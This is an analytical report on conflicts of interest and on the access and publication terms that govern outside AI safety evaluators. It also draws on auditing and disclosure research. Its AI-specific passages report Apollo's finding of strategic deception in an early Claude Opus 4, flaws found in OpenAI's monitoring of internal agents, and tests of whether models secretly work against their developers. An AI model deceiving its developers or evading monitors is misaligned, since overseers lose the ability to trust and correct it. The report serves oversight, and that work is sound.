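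When NPR asked about the potential conflict of interest, Accenture pointed to the two companies' press releases, which did not mention it, and Anthropic did not respond. Anthropic has acknowledged that standards for funding, access and reporting are unsettled, and it is discussing pilots in which nonprofits would use their own money. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, but readers cannot tell from that figure how much Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it.

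The joint business increases what Accenture could lose by upsetting Anthropic. Suppose an evaluator earns a profit of $2 million a year from evaluating a developer and $20 million from selling services with it. If a harsh report might end both, the evaluator could lose $22 million a year, eleven times its profit from the evaluation alone. Even with a flat evaluation fee, it could still lose the $20 million from the joint business.

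DeAngelo's argument about large auditors partly applies here, because Accenture has thousands of other clients it could lose, many of whom buy its advice on technology. But that risk depends on an omission being exposed, and Anthropic controls most of the records that could expose one.

Developers gain further influence by choosing their evaluators. Experts have raised this concern about both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Faculty's work was still at an early stage in October, and it had more limited access and publication rights than METR.

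### Goodfire, OpenAI and Anthropic

Goodfire develops tools for interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model as it produces an answer. In November 2026 OpenAI chose it as one of four embedded assessors. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, had invested in Goodfire's $50 million funding round in April 2025.

A second tie runs in the other direction. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

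The two ties could pull Goodfire's judgement in opposite directions. Goodfire might gain from a report that embarrasses OpenAI if Anthropic owns part of it, but it might prefer to please OpenAI if it hopes for a better offer. Outsiders cannot tell whether the two ties cancel out, because they do not know how strong either is. The public announcements do not give the size of Anthropic's stake or make clear whether it still holds the shares, or whether they give it any control. Goodfire's refusal of the offer is some evidence that it values its independence, or at least thinks it can do better alone.

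Goodfire's role makes the conflict of interest less serious than it first looks. Its researchers will study models during training and help debug them, and their main audience is OpenAI's own staff, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. In that case, OpenAI is the principal and can drop an adviser who gives poor advice. The ties would matter more if regulators or the public began to treat Goodfire's published findings as confirmation that OpenAI's models are safe.

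### What AEF-1 requires

AEF-1 is the voluntary standard under which SecureBio disclosed how few days it had to test OpenAI's Astra. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published the standard on 4 December 2025. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, founded and chairs the forum, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Early users of AEF-1 include Transluce, METR and SecureBio.

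The first money clause requires that the developer must not have exercised "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". This clearly rules out a subsidiary that tests its parent's models. It is less clear whether it rules out a company like Scale, where one developer invested $14.3 billion and owns 49% but cannot vote. A strict reader would treat that investment as financial control, while a lenient reader would not, because the developer has no vote.

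In its open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the AI Evaluator Forum also rejects any payment "or other reward" that depends on the findings. That wording would cover free credits or a consulting contract promised in return for a favorable report, but not an evaluator's unspoken hope of being invited back, since the developer has promised nothing.

The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation. A checklist has a question on whether any evaluation staff on the project also work for the developer or its direct competitors, and others on shares in the companies, including some held by a spouse or dependant.

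The September letter is stricter than AEF-1's control clause in one respect, because it says embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers. The Accenture arrangement appears to breach this condition. More than 100 people signed the letter, including the heads of several evaluation organisations. But it is not binding, and Anthropic announced its work with Accenture in the same month.

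### Objections to the standard

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026), a researcher who studies collective behaviour, argued that many of the forum's members share staff, board members and donors with one another and with the AI industry. For example, one METR board member had been a founding adviser to Transluce. People involved in the forum responded by pointing to its standard, AEF-1. Bak-Coleman replied on 3 December, in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), that the standard has serious gaps. The forum has had little time to answer the second post.

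The clearest gap is that the staffing question covers only people who *simultaneously* work for the developer, so someone who left the company last month can answer no. The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman points to a METR report evaluating OpenAI that credits a researcher who had recently left the company. The report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention the former job.

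The same wording does not cover jobs that people hope to get. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed, published in November 2026 shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public, involved an evaluator who was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The checklist answer on simultaneous employment was still "no". Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures, which suggests that METR volunteered the information even though the question did not require it. A less scrupulous evaluator could have given the same answer and said nothing more.

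The control clause covers only the developer under evaluation, so a competitor such as OpenAI could control an evaluator that tests Anthropic's models without breaching the clause. The evaluator would have to disclose any stake OpenAI held. Goodfire would likewise have to disclose Anthropic's stake if it followed the standard and Anthropic still held the shares. US heart specialists use a stricter rule when they write treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to a company that makes a competing drug may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations.

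The checklist's questions about family are also narrow. Bak-Coleman imagines a founder who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, leaves to start an evaluation organisation, and then tests the company. Their father funds both organisations, and the sister offers the founder a well-paid job during the test. None of the specific questions would reveal any of this.

Bak-Coleman's last two complaints are that donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that AEF-1 cannot deal with an evaluator's fear of losing future access. An evaluator can partly fix the donor problem by asking its largest donors whether they own shares in the companies it tests, as it already asks its staff. But a foundation whose wealth is invested in many funds may not give a full answer.

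Bak-Coleman is right about most of the specific questions, and several would be easy to fix. AEF-1 could replace "simultaneously" with "in the past four years" and add a question about job talks. But the examples somewhat overstate how much an evaluator could hide while complying, because AEF-1 also contains the general duty to disclose relevant conflicts. An evaluator that concealed a pending job offer would probably breach that duty even if it answered every specific question truthfully. The general duty does have a weakness, because the evaluator decides which conflicts are relevant.

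Stricter rules could also shrink an already small field, because banning everyone with a past tie would exclude much of the available talent. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies during their careers. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff and that some of its evaluators have close personal relationships with such staff. A compromise based on the heart specialists' rule would let a former OpenAI employee help run tests on OpenAI's models but give them no say over the conclusions.

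*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends both mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. OpenAI's protocols for its embedded assessors also include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period deals with a developer's job offer better than disclosure does, because it makes the offer less valuable to the evaluator while they are writing the report.

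### Experiments on disclosure

All these proposals assume that people who know about a conflict of interest can protect themselves. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published an experiment that cast doubt on this. They asked students to estimate the value of the coins in several jars and paid them more for being accurate. The students saw each jar briefly from a distance and received written advice from another student who had examined it more closely.

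The researchers paid one group of advisers more when the estimator was accurate, and the other two groups more when the estimator guessed high. Estimators learned of the incentive to push their guesses up in only one of those two groups.

| What advisers earned money for | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| High estimates, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
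| High estimates, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosing the conflict made the advisers exaggerate by another $4. Estimators became more sceptical, and the gap between the advice and their own estimates grew from $3.35 to $6.02. This $2.67 increase was too small to offset the extra exaggeration, so estimators earned less with disclosure than without it, and advisers earned more.

Cain and colleagues offered two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect the other person to discount their advice, and they may feel less guilty about biased advice once that person has been warned. The second is more worrying for evaluators because it could affect people who don't intend to deceive anyone. An evaluator who has disclosed a tie might feel freer to settle a close scoring decision in the developer's favour.

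The result is probably too pessimistic for AI evaluation, because the advisers were anonymous students who had no reputation to protect and could report any number they liked. An evaluator that publishes its counting rules and gives the principal the logs has much less room to exaggerate.

A 2004 study by the US Federal Trade Commission found that disclosure can also confuse customers, even if the adviser's behaviour does not change. The government had proposed that mortgage brokers disclose the payments they received from lenders. The commission's economists showed more than 500 recent mortgage customers the costs of two hypothetical loans, one from a broker and one directly from a lender, and asked which was cheaper. When the broker's loan was cheaper, about 90% of people who saw no disclosure answered correctly, compared with 63% to 72% of those who saw a disclosure, depending on the version.

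The broker's payment was already part of the loan's price, but many people seem to have treated it as an extra cost. Lenders also profited from loans they made directly, yet the proposed rule did not require them to disclose a comparable figure. The disclosure therefore made brokers look expensive even when they were cheaper.

AI evaluation has the same imbalance, because AEF-1 is voluntary. METR discloses its free credits, its shared office and its staff's friendships, whereas the press releases about Accenture did not mention the company's joint business with Anthropic. A reader comparing the documents could easily conclude that METR has the greater conflict of interest. If readers penalise the organisations that disclose most, others will disclose less.

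### When disclosure has helped

Later experiments found conditions in which disclosure works better. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang reported in 2009 that disclosure reduced bias when the people receiving advice could also penalise the adviser. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein reported in 2014 that advisers who could choose whether to accept a conflict often avoided it if they would have to disclose it. The advisers in the coin experiment could not choose, because the researchers set their pay.

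Evaluators can avoid many ties by refusing a consulting contract, declining an investment or returning unused credits. Having to disclose a tie may deter some of them from accepting it, and this benefit does not depend on readers knowing how to adjust for the tie. The effect is weaker for ties an evaluator needs, such as access to unreleased models.

Disclosure can also push payments into forms the rules don't cover. Santosh Anagol, Shawn Cole and Shayak Sarkar sent people trained to pose as customers to life insurance agents in India around the time a new rule made agents disclose their commissions on one type of policy. The agents became less likely to recommend that policy, but they switched to recommending other policies with high commissions they did not have to disclose. A standard that covered evaluators' cash fees but not their credits or job negotiations would encourage the same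 shift.

### What a principal can do with a disclosed tie

Even when evaluators honestly disclose their financial ties, it is hard for readers to calculate how much to trust a clean report. Suppose 30 out of 100 models have a serious flaw, and honest evaluators find 27 of the 30 without raising any false alarms. They issue 73 clean reports, three of which are wrong, so a model with a clean report has a 4% chance of a serious flaw. That chance rises to about 8% if a tenth of evaluators hide every flaw they find, and to 19% if half do.

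A reader who learns that the developer paid the evaluator still does not know which of these figures to use. Disclosing the amount helps a little, but a $400,000 benefit is trivial to a large consulting firm and could be a quarter of a small nonprofit's budget, so a useful disclosure would give the evaluator's income from each developer as a share of its total income. It would also cover credits, equity, joint business and job talks, and every evaluator would answer the same questions.

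Some principals can act on a disclosure. A hospital that learns its vendor takes credits from one of the three chatbot developers can hire another vendor or insist on seeing the logs. A government can exclude the evaluator from a contract. A developer's board can ask for a different evaluator, although it may prefer the one that management chose. The public can usually only trust the report less, and if every available evaluator has ties, there is no better report to read.

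Disclosure is more valuable when a principal uses it to decide which reports to check. In the earlier example of 50 clean reports a year, a 20% chance of exposure was enough to keep an evaluator honest if it had $15 million to lose and each dollar the developer spent on a side payment was worth only $0.30 to it. Suppose ten of those reports come from evaluators that are also the developer's business partners. The developer can hide a side payment more cheaply in a real commercial contract, so these evaluators might get $0.75 from each dollar. Keeping them honest would then take a 50% chance of exposure.

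A principal that knows which evaluators are the developer's business partners can check five of their ten reports (50%) and eight of the other 40 (20%), for a total of 13. If it doesn't know, it has to check half of all 50 reports. That is 12 more checks, which at $200,000 each add $2.4 million a year. The saving depends on evaluators telling the truth about their ties. A partner that hid its business with the developer would face only a 20% chance of a back-check, so the principal also needs a penalty for false disclosures and some way to inspect the evaluator's accounts.

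## Access and publication terms as a form of payment

METR accepts no fees from developers, but its need for access is one of its strongest reasons to stay on good terms with them, and an inspection of its accounts would not reveal this. Access lets an evaluator publish work that almost nobody else can do, which attracts donors, recruits and further invitations. In August 2026, METR reported that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. A developer can take away some of these benefits without giving a reason, by no longer inviting the evaluator.

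METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without permission. The report discloses that METR's need for strong relationships with companies influenced both the design of the exercise and smaller decisions along the way. METR contested relatively few redactions, sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

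It also let participants withdraw silently at any time before they approved the use of their non-public information. The report names four companies, and readers cannot tell whether a fifth joined and then left.

METR stands by its conclusions, and the terms were better than some earlier ones, which required it to submit reports for approval. Dropping a weak claim is often good practice. But all these concessions were ones developers would prefer, and readers can't judge their combined effect.

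Access can be a cheaper way to influence an evaluator than cash. In the earlier honesty condition, a dollar spent on a disguised side payment was usually worth less than a dollar to the evaluator. Suppose a developer spends $300,000 of staff time hosting an evaluator, and the evaluator values such a visit at $2 million in future grants and reputation. If a harsh report would cut the chance of another visit from 90% to 50%, honesty costs the evaluator $800,000 on average. If being exposed for softening a report would cost the evaluator $5 million, the chance of exposure must be at least 16% to keep it honest.

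Apollo Research's record suggests that one harsh report need not end an evaluator's relationship with a developer. In May 2025 Apollo, which tests whether models deceive their developers, found that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. Apollo's *Scheming research* lists an assessment of another Anthropic model four months later. In February 2026 Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of a third, so evaluators can refuse too. Apollo's work also depends heavily on one company, since 12 of the 16 entries on its list concern OpenAI's models.

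Evaluators can also test some models without needing the developer's permission. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of two DeepSeek models that were done without the company's involvement. This is a useful fallback for released models, but it doesn't work for a model that exists only on the developer's servers.

### The agreements of October and November 2026

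In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for embedded evaluators and said they should publish key findings "without editorial control". A few days later, OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

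Reuters reported that Anthropic announced three tiers of access on 15 October. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. One of the agreements concerns reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and the developer's software rewards good results.

| Agreement | Scope and length | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report | Limited to a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
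| Anthropic, second tier | – | More information than the first tier | No approval needed; evaluators can publicly challenge redactions |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Risks, incidents and company practices; six METR staff | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams have, minus customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | No veto over findings; narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly challenge |
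| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it; six people for four months | Agreed models, periods and questions; approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment, of monitoring, still under discussion | Versions of the model, its recorded behaviour and monitoring records from that run | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
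| OpenAI and Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests; six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Selected models, test results, safety documents and approved staff | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Analysis of models' inner workings during training, to find and fix faults | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

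METR's agreement with Anthropic is the least restrictive. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The company compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The comparison overstates METR's independence, because a bank, unlike Anthropic, can't choose or dismiss its inspectors.

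Anthropic's tiers also let it grant or withhold promotions. It said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after the current review. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models operate and build a working relationship. A trial period makes some sense, since newcomers can misread unfamiliar records, but it means that a first-tier evaluator needs Anthropic's approval for the same reports that Anthropic will use to decide whether to promote the evaluator. Publishing the criteria for promotion would make it harder for Anthropic to reward a friendly report.

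OpenAI's agreements are narrower than the "employee-like access" that Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four organisations can read the company's Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

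Money does not explain the differences between the four agreements. OpenAI pays Apollo and Goodfire, while METR and Transluce take no fee but may accept credits, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). Yet METR's access is limited to one training run. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within that run, but it would have no way to find a worse problem in a different run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that METR had proposed a broader survey.

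Mowshowitz saw a larger gap in that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Checking this was one of the main jobs Anthropic had in mind for embedded evaluators. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the research team. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, and OpenAI contests the suit, but the restrictions listed in the article largely match those in the evaluators' own announcements.

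These limits affect some principals more than others. OpenAI says that its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees such matters for the board of the OpenAI Foundation, will see the full reports and can question the evaluators directly. Redactions therefore don't limit what the committee sees, but it learns only about the models and questions that OpenAI agreed to include. Both the redactions and the agreed scope limit what the public learns.

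The terms have improved in one respect since the summer, because Apollo can now explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Even a brief note that evidence is missing lets readers discount the report. In the summer pilot, which ran from 21 July to 11 August, one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report, published only a broad summary and could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted from it, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

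### Conversations with staff

Evaluators learn a lot from employees, who know which records exist and which official accounts are incomplete. Apollo can speak freely only with people OpenAI has approved, though it can ask OpenAI to approve more. If any other employee approaches Apollo's researchers, the researchers must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

Apollo also cannot publish information from staff conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that someone switched off a monitoring system for a week during training, Apollo can ask OpenAI to attest to this. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can look for a gap in the monitoring records, if the agreed models and dates cover those records. If it finds no proof, it can publish only that OpenAI declined an attestation and explain how this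 limits its conclusions.

The rule has a reasonable purpose, because engineers misremember things and a careful evaluator would want confirmation anyway. The evaluator's right to disclose a refusal also gives OpenAI some reason to confirm true statements. But OpenAI might refuse because the claim is wrong, secret or embarrassing, and readers cannot tell which. A request for attestation could also expose the source. If only three people knew about the monitoring gap, OpenAI could probably guess who had talked.

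OpenAI's employees already had reason to be careful about talking to outside evaluators. Around the beginning of October, the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni said OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes his statement that he never shared the company's intellectual property. The three called the stated reasons a pretext and warned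 that their dismissal had made colleagues afraid to speak.

OpenAI says a thorough investigation found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said the breach went beyond what the researchers' letter described, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It did not specify the further breach.

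Outsiders can't settle this dispute from what the two sides have released. OpenAI may have had a good reason that it cannot publish without revealing more sensitive information, or it may have used a vague rule to remove inconvenient staff. One of Balesni's fears was that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut off METR, but METR was among the four organisations in November.

Future evaluations could suffer even if OpenAI's account is correct. The company's remaining staff know that they can lose their jobs over a wrong decision about what to share, and the public statements don't make clear what they may share. The safest response for an engineer is to tell evaluators less. The evaluators may never notice, because they don't know what the engineer would otherwise have told them.

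### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

The clearest example of the effect of publication terms is METR's study of how far AI was accelerating Anthropic's development of new AI. This question matters for recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems develop their own successors. The study ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and was separate from the embedded-evaluator programme, which began later.

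METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of computing power, internal surveys and other sensitive data, and it interviewed about 15 key staff within a predefined scope. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. In return for this access, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published report. METR could publish its overall conclusions and state whether they depended on any redacted information.

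METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It submitted a report of about 100 pages. METR wrote that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for the public version, as quoted by Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

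Readers can still see that Anthropic's combined benchmark index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but they have much less to go on for the next 12 months. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck that would stop progress in that period, but it was not confident, because its understanding had changed several times as it received more detailed information. A legislator deciding how urgently to act would especially want to see the analysis of possible bottlenecks, but Anthropic redacted it.

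METR acknowledged that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal and that the report does not make the evidence transparent, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret the data. Other experts might have reached a different conclusion from the same records, so readers depend on METR's skill as well as its honesty.

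Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but wrote that revealing exactly what was driving the acceleration would be commercially sensitive and "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his post.

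His argument is plausible, since a report that warns about acceleration should not cause more of it. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's lead over its rivals, and nobody can weigh the two motives without reading the missing text. An evaluator that has read it can help. In March 2026, METR reviewed the unredacted version of a different Anthropic report and judged the redactions on their scope, justification, materiality and whether they struck a reasonable balance with the public's interest in transparency (METR, 2026). Such a review is more useful than a notice that text is missing, although readers still have to trust METR.

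The November work also provides some evidence that dependence on access did not silence METR. In a separate review released at the same time, METR found that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The finding was awkward for Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public. However, McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions about acceleration, so a finding that Anthropic strongly disputed would be a harder test of whether METR's dependence on access silences it.

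### Reasons to limit access and publication

Developers do have secrets to protect. An embedded evaluator may learn which training methods work and, without copying any files, pass on knowledge that could save a rival months of failed experiments. Developers are particularly worried about evaluators who work at one company and then another. According to Reuters, the measures under discussion included having employees watch embedded teams and barring evaluators from working inside two developers at once. In the summer test of OpenAI's monitoring, staff accompanied the two outside researchers on site, and the laptops they used never left the premises.

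Each outside organisation also gives attackers another target. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the second, attackers probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information in either case. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and restricts details of unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codename (METR, *How we protect confidential information*, 2026). Such precautions lower the risk, but a small nonprofit will struggle to match the defences of a company with thousands of employees.

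Security research supports restricting access to the most valuable files. A 2024 RAND report on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, identified 38 ways to attack them and recommended that companies give fewer people access. That year, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that auditors who can only send prompts to a model cannot do rigorous work. They suggested technical, physical and legal safeguards, such as working on the developer's premises, so that auditors could see more without greatly increasing the risk of leaks.

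Publication can also help people misuse a model. In SecureBio's field, for example, a precise account of what a model gets right about a pathogen could serve as instructions. Details of a flaw in a monitoring system are dangerous mainly until the developer fixes it. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, though they had not verified this. For such flaws, delaying publication of the details would often protect the public as well as permanently redacting them would.

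The danger of misuse can justify keeping some evidence out of a public report, but not hiding it from an evaluator or a board. Trade secrets are a better reason to limit what evaluators see, and an evaluator can often answer a question about a model's behaviour without knowing its architecture. Neither argument justifies a veto over conclusions, since a finding such as "the safeguards failed" gives a rival almost nothing to copy.

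A ban on working with two developers could also weaken an evaluator's reason to be honest. In the earlier model, an evaluator with N clients stays honest only if the chance of exposure is at least 1/N. If developers applied the ban to whole organisations, N would fall to 1, and the evaluator would stay honest only if exposure were certain. A ban that applied only to individuals would avoid this problem, because METR could send different people to Anthropic and OpenAI, as long as it kept the two companies' confidential information apart.

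### Comparison with proposed minimum terms

In its open letter of September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum asked for much more than OpenAI agreed to in November. One condition is that embedded evaluators have the same access as a company's highly privileged employees and can speak to relevant staff candidly, one to one. Anthropic's agreement with METR comes close to meeting this condition, but excludes model architecture. Apollo's list of approved staff does not meet it. OpenAI does better on another condition, prompt and unfiltered communication with the board, if its safety committee works as the company describes.

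The AI Evaluator Forum also wants developers to embed several organisations and let them explain where their conclusions differ. OpenAI chose four, but they will work on mostly separate questions. If Transluce finds the alignment tests adequate and METR finds misbehaviour in one training run, the two results might neither support nor contradict each other. Two evaluators with the same question and records would provide a better check.

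The letter's condition on redactions lets developers remove material to protect critical interests in intellectual property, security or public safety, among other things, as long as the process has a time limit. Anthropic's reasons for redacting METR's November report would arguably qualify. The condition would stop a developer from delaying a report indefinitely or cutting a finding because it was embarrassing, but it doesn't limit how much of the evidence a developer can remove.

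A separate proposal from January 2026 offers a way to compare access itself. It distinguishes three levels, intended to clarify what "appropriate" access means in the European code of practice:

- At the lowest level, evaluators can query the model but see none of its internals and get minimal information about it. This might be enough for a minor update to an existing model.
- The middle level adds partial access to the model's internals and substantial information.
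- The highest level gives full access to the internals and comprehensive information.

The 2026 agreements only partly fit these levels. METR has nearly comprehensive information about Anthropic's risk practices but no access to model architecture. Apollo gets training data and intermediate versions of OpenAI's models, but only for agreed periods and questions. The levels also describe only what an evaluator can see, so a developer could grant the highest level and still require approval before publication.

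Renewal is the hardest term to regulate. The Forum wants protection from retaliation, including hostile lawsuits and the loss of funding, but a developer that is unhappy with a report can let a four-month pilot end. A longer contract would help. If the evaluator in the $2 million example already had a binding right to its next visit, it could not lose that visit over a harsh report, and the $800,000 penalty for honesty would not apply until the contract came up for renewal.

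## Audit rights over logs and fees

A longer contract can protect an evaluator from an unhappy developer, but it gives the principal no way to check the evaluator's work. The principal needs an audit right, a contractual or legal right to inspect the evaluator's records. A hospital or government that hires its own evaluator can write one into the contract. When the developer hires the evaluator, the public has no contract and depends on the law for this right.

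Audit rights often fail when someone tries to use them. Much of the evidence comes from large US employers, which have spent years trying to get their own health-plan data.

### Employers and their health-plan data

Most large US employers pay their workers' medical bills from their own funds and hire a third-party administrator, often an insurer, to process the claims. The administrator decides which bills to pay and keeps the record of every payment, much as an evaluation vendor runs the tests and keeps the logs.

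The healthcare logistics company Owens & Minor asked its health plan administrator, Anthem, for its claims data in September 2021. According to Owens & Minor's *Plaintiffs' Original Complaint* (2024), Anthem said first that it could not provide the data and then that it would not. It refused to release the amount each provider had billed and the amount the plan had allowed, saying these might reveal confidential arrangements with providers. An employer needs both figures to see whether it paid more than the provider billed. In August 2022, after Owens & Minor had hired lawyers, Anthem agreed to supply both figures, but its draft agreement left them out and would have released Anthem from liability for inaccurate or incomplete data.

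Owens & Minor sued for the data in 2023 and got part of it. In November 2024 it sued again, alleging that Anthem had paid some claims twice and kept rebates, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars. A judge halted that case in April 2025 because of an earlier antitrust settlement, according to The Source on Healthcare's *Litigation & Enforcement Highlights*. The two companies then reached a confidential settlement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthem Settles With Owens & Minor Over Handling of Health Claims* (2026). More than four years after the first request, only one side's account of what the data contained is public.

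Congress had already tried to prevent such disputes in the Consolidated Appropriations Act of 2021, which banned gag clauses, contract terms that restrict what a health plan can do with its data. The Department of Labor's *FAQs About Affordable Care Act and Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2021 Implementation* (2023) explains that a plan may not sign a contract that restricts it from electronically accessing de-identified claims (records without names or other identifying details) or sharing them with its advisers.

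The ban on gag clauses applies to the plans, not to their administrators. If an administrator refuses to remove a gag clause, the employer that signed the contract is breaking the law. The ban also does not require anyone to hand anything over. Leader's Edge (2026) reports that some administrators now cite general concerns about privacy or proprietary data instead of their contracts.

Each health plan must certify every year that its contracts comply, but its administrator may sign for it. *Employers Still Struggle to Access Insurers' Health Cost Data* (Bloomberg Law, 2024) reports that the vast majority of insurers and administrators had done so by the end of 2023, while employers still complained that insurers were hiding cost data. A certificate signed by the company that holds the data is weak evidence that its client can get the data.

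Federal agencies clarified the ban on gag clauses in January 2025. The Department of Labor's *FAQs About Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2021 Implementation Part 69* (2025) treats several common restrictions as gag clauses, such as limiting a plan to a statistically significant sample of its data, to one review a year, or to reading the data on the administrator's premises, unless the plan can get its data electronically in some other way.

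Small samples can miss some errors almost completely. To spot a bill that the administrator paid twice, an auditor needs to see both payments. A random 1% sample of claims has a 1 in 10,000 chance of including both, so the auditor would probably find no duplicates even if there were 2,000.

Kraft Heinz (2023) made a similar complaint about Aetna. It accused Aetna of approving thousands of duplicate claims and, when asked for data, of producing only records that Aetna had selected. Five months later Kraft Heinz dropped the suit in favour of arbitration, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kraft Panel Drops Aetna Claims Data Suit in Favor of Arbitration* (2023). Arbitration is usually private, so other employers may learn nothing from the outcome.

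Aetna has also tried to force the food services company Aramark into arbitration. A divided panel of appeal judges refused in December 2025, but the full court agreed in April 2026 to rehear the question, according to Law360's *Aramark Services v. Aetna Life Ins*. *DOL Backs Aramark Bid To Avoid Aetna ERISA Suit Arbitration* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the Labor Department backed Aramark in September. In a second case, Aramark accuses another administrator, QCC, of charging undisclosed fees and limiting its ability to examine spending. A judge let most of that case proceed in August 2026, according to PLANSPONSOR's *ERISA Claims Against Independence Administrators Survive Dismissal Bid*.

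None of these cases has produced a public ruling on whether the administrator overcharged. An employer with tens of millions of dollars at stake can afford years of litigation, but a hospital disputing a $300,000 evaluation cannot, so its contract has to work without a lawsuit.

### Ownership, copies and retention

If the hospital owns the logs, the evaluator cannot refuse access by claiming to own them, and the hospital can give them to a rival evaluator for rescoring. An evaluator can weaken this right by defining the hospital's property narrowly, as "results", and treating everything else as part of its own platform. The contract should therefore list what a log contains, including prompts, model outputs, errors and grading instructions. Even then, the hospital may still have to sue to obtain the logs, as Owens & Minor did for claims data it considered its own.

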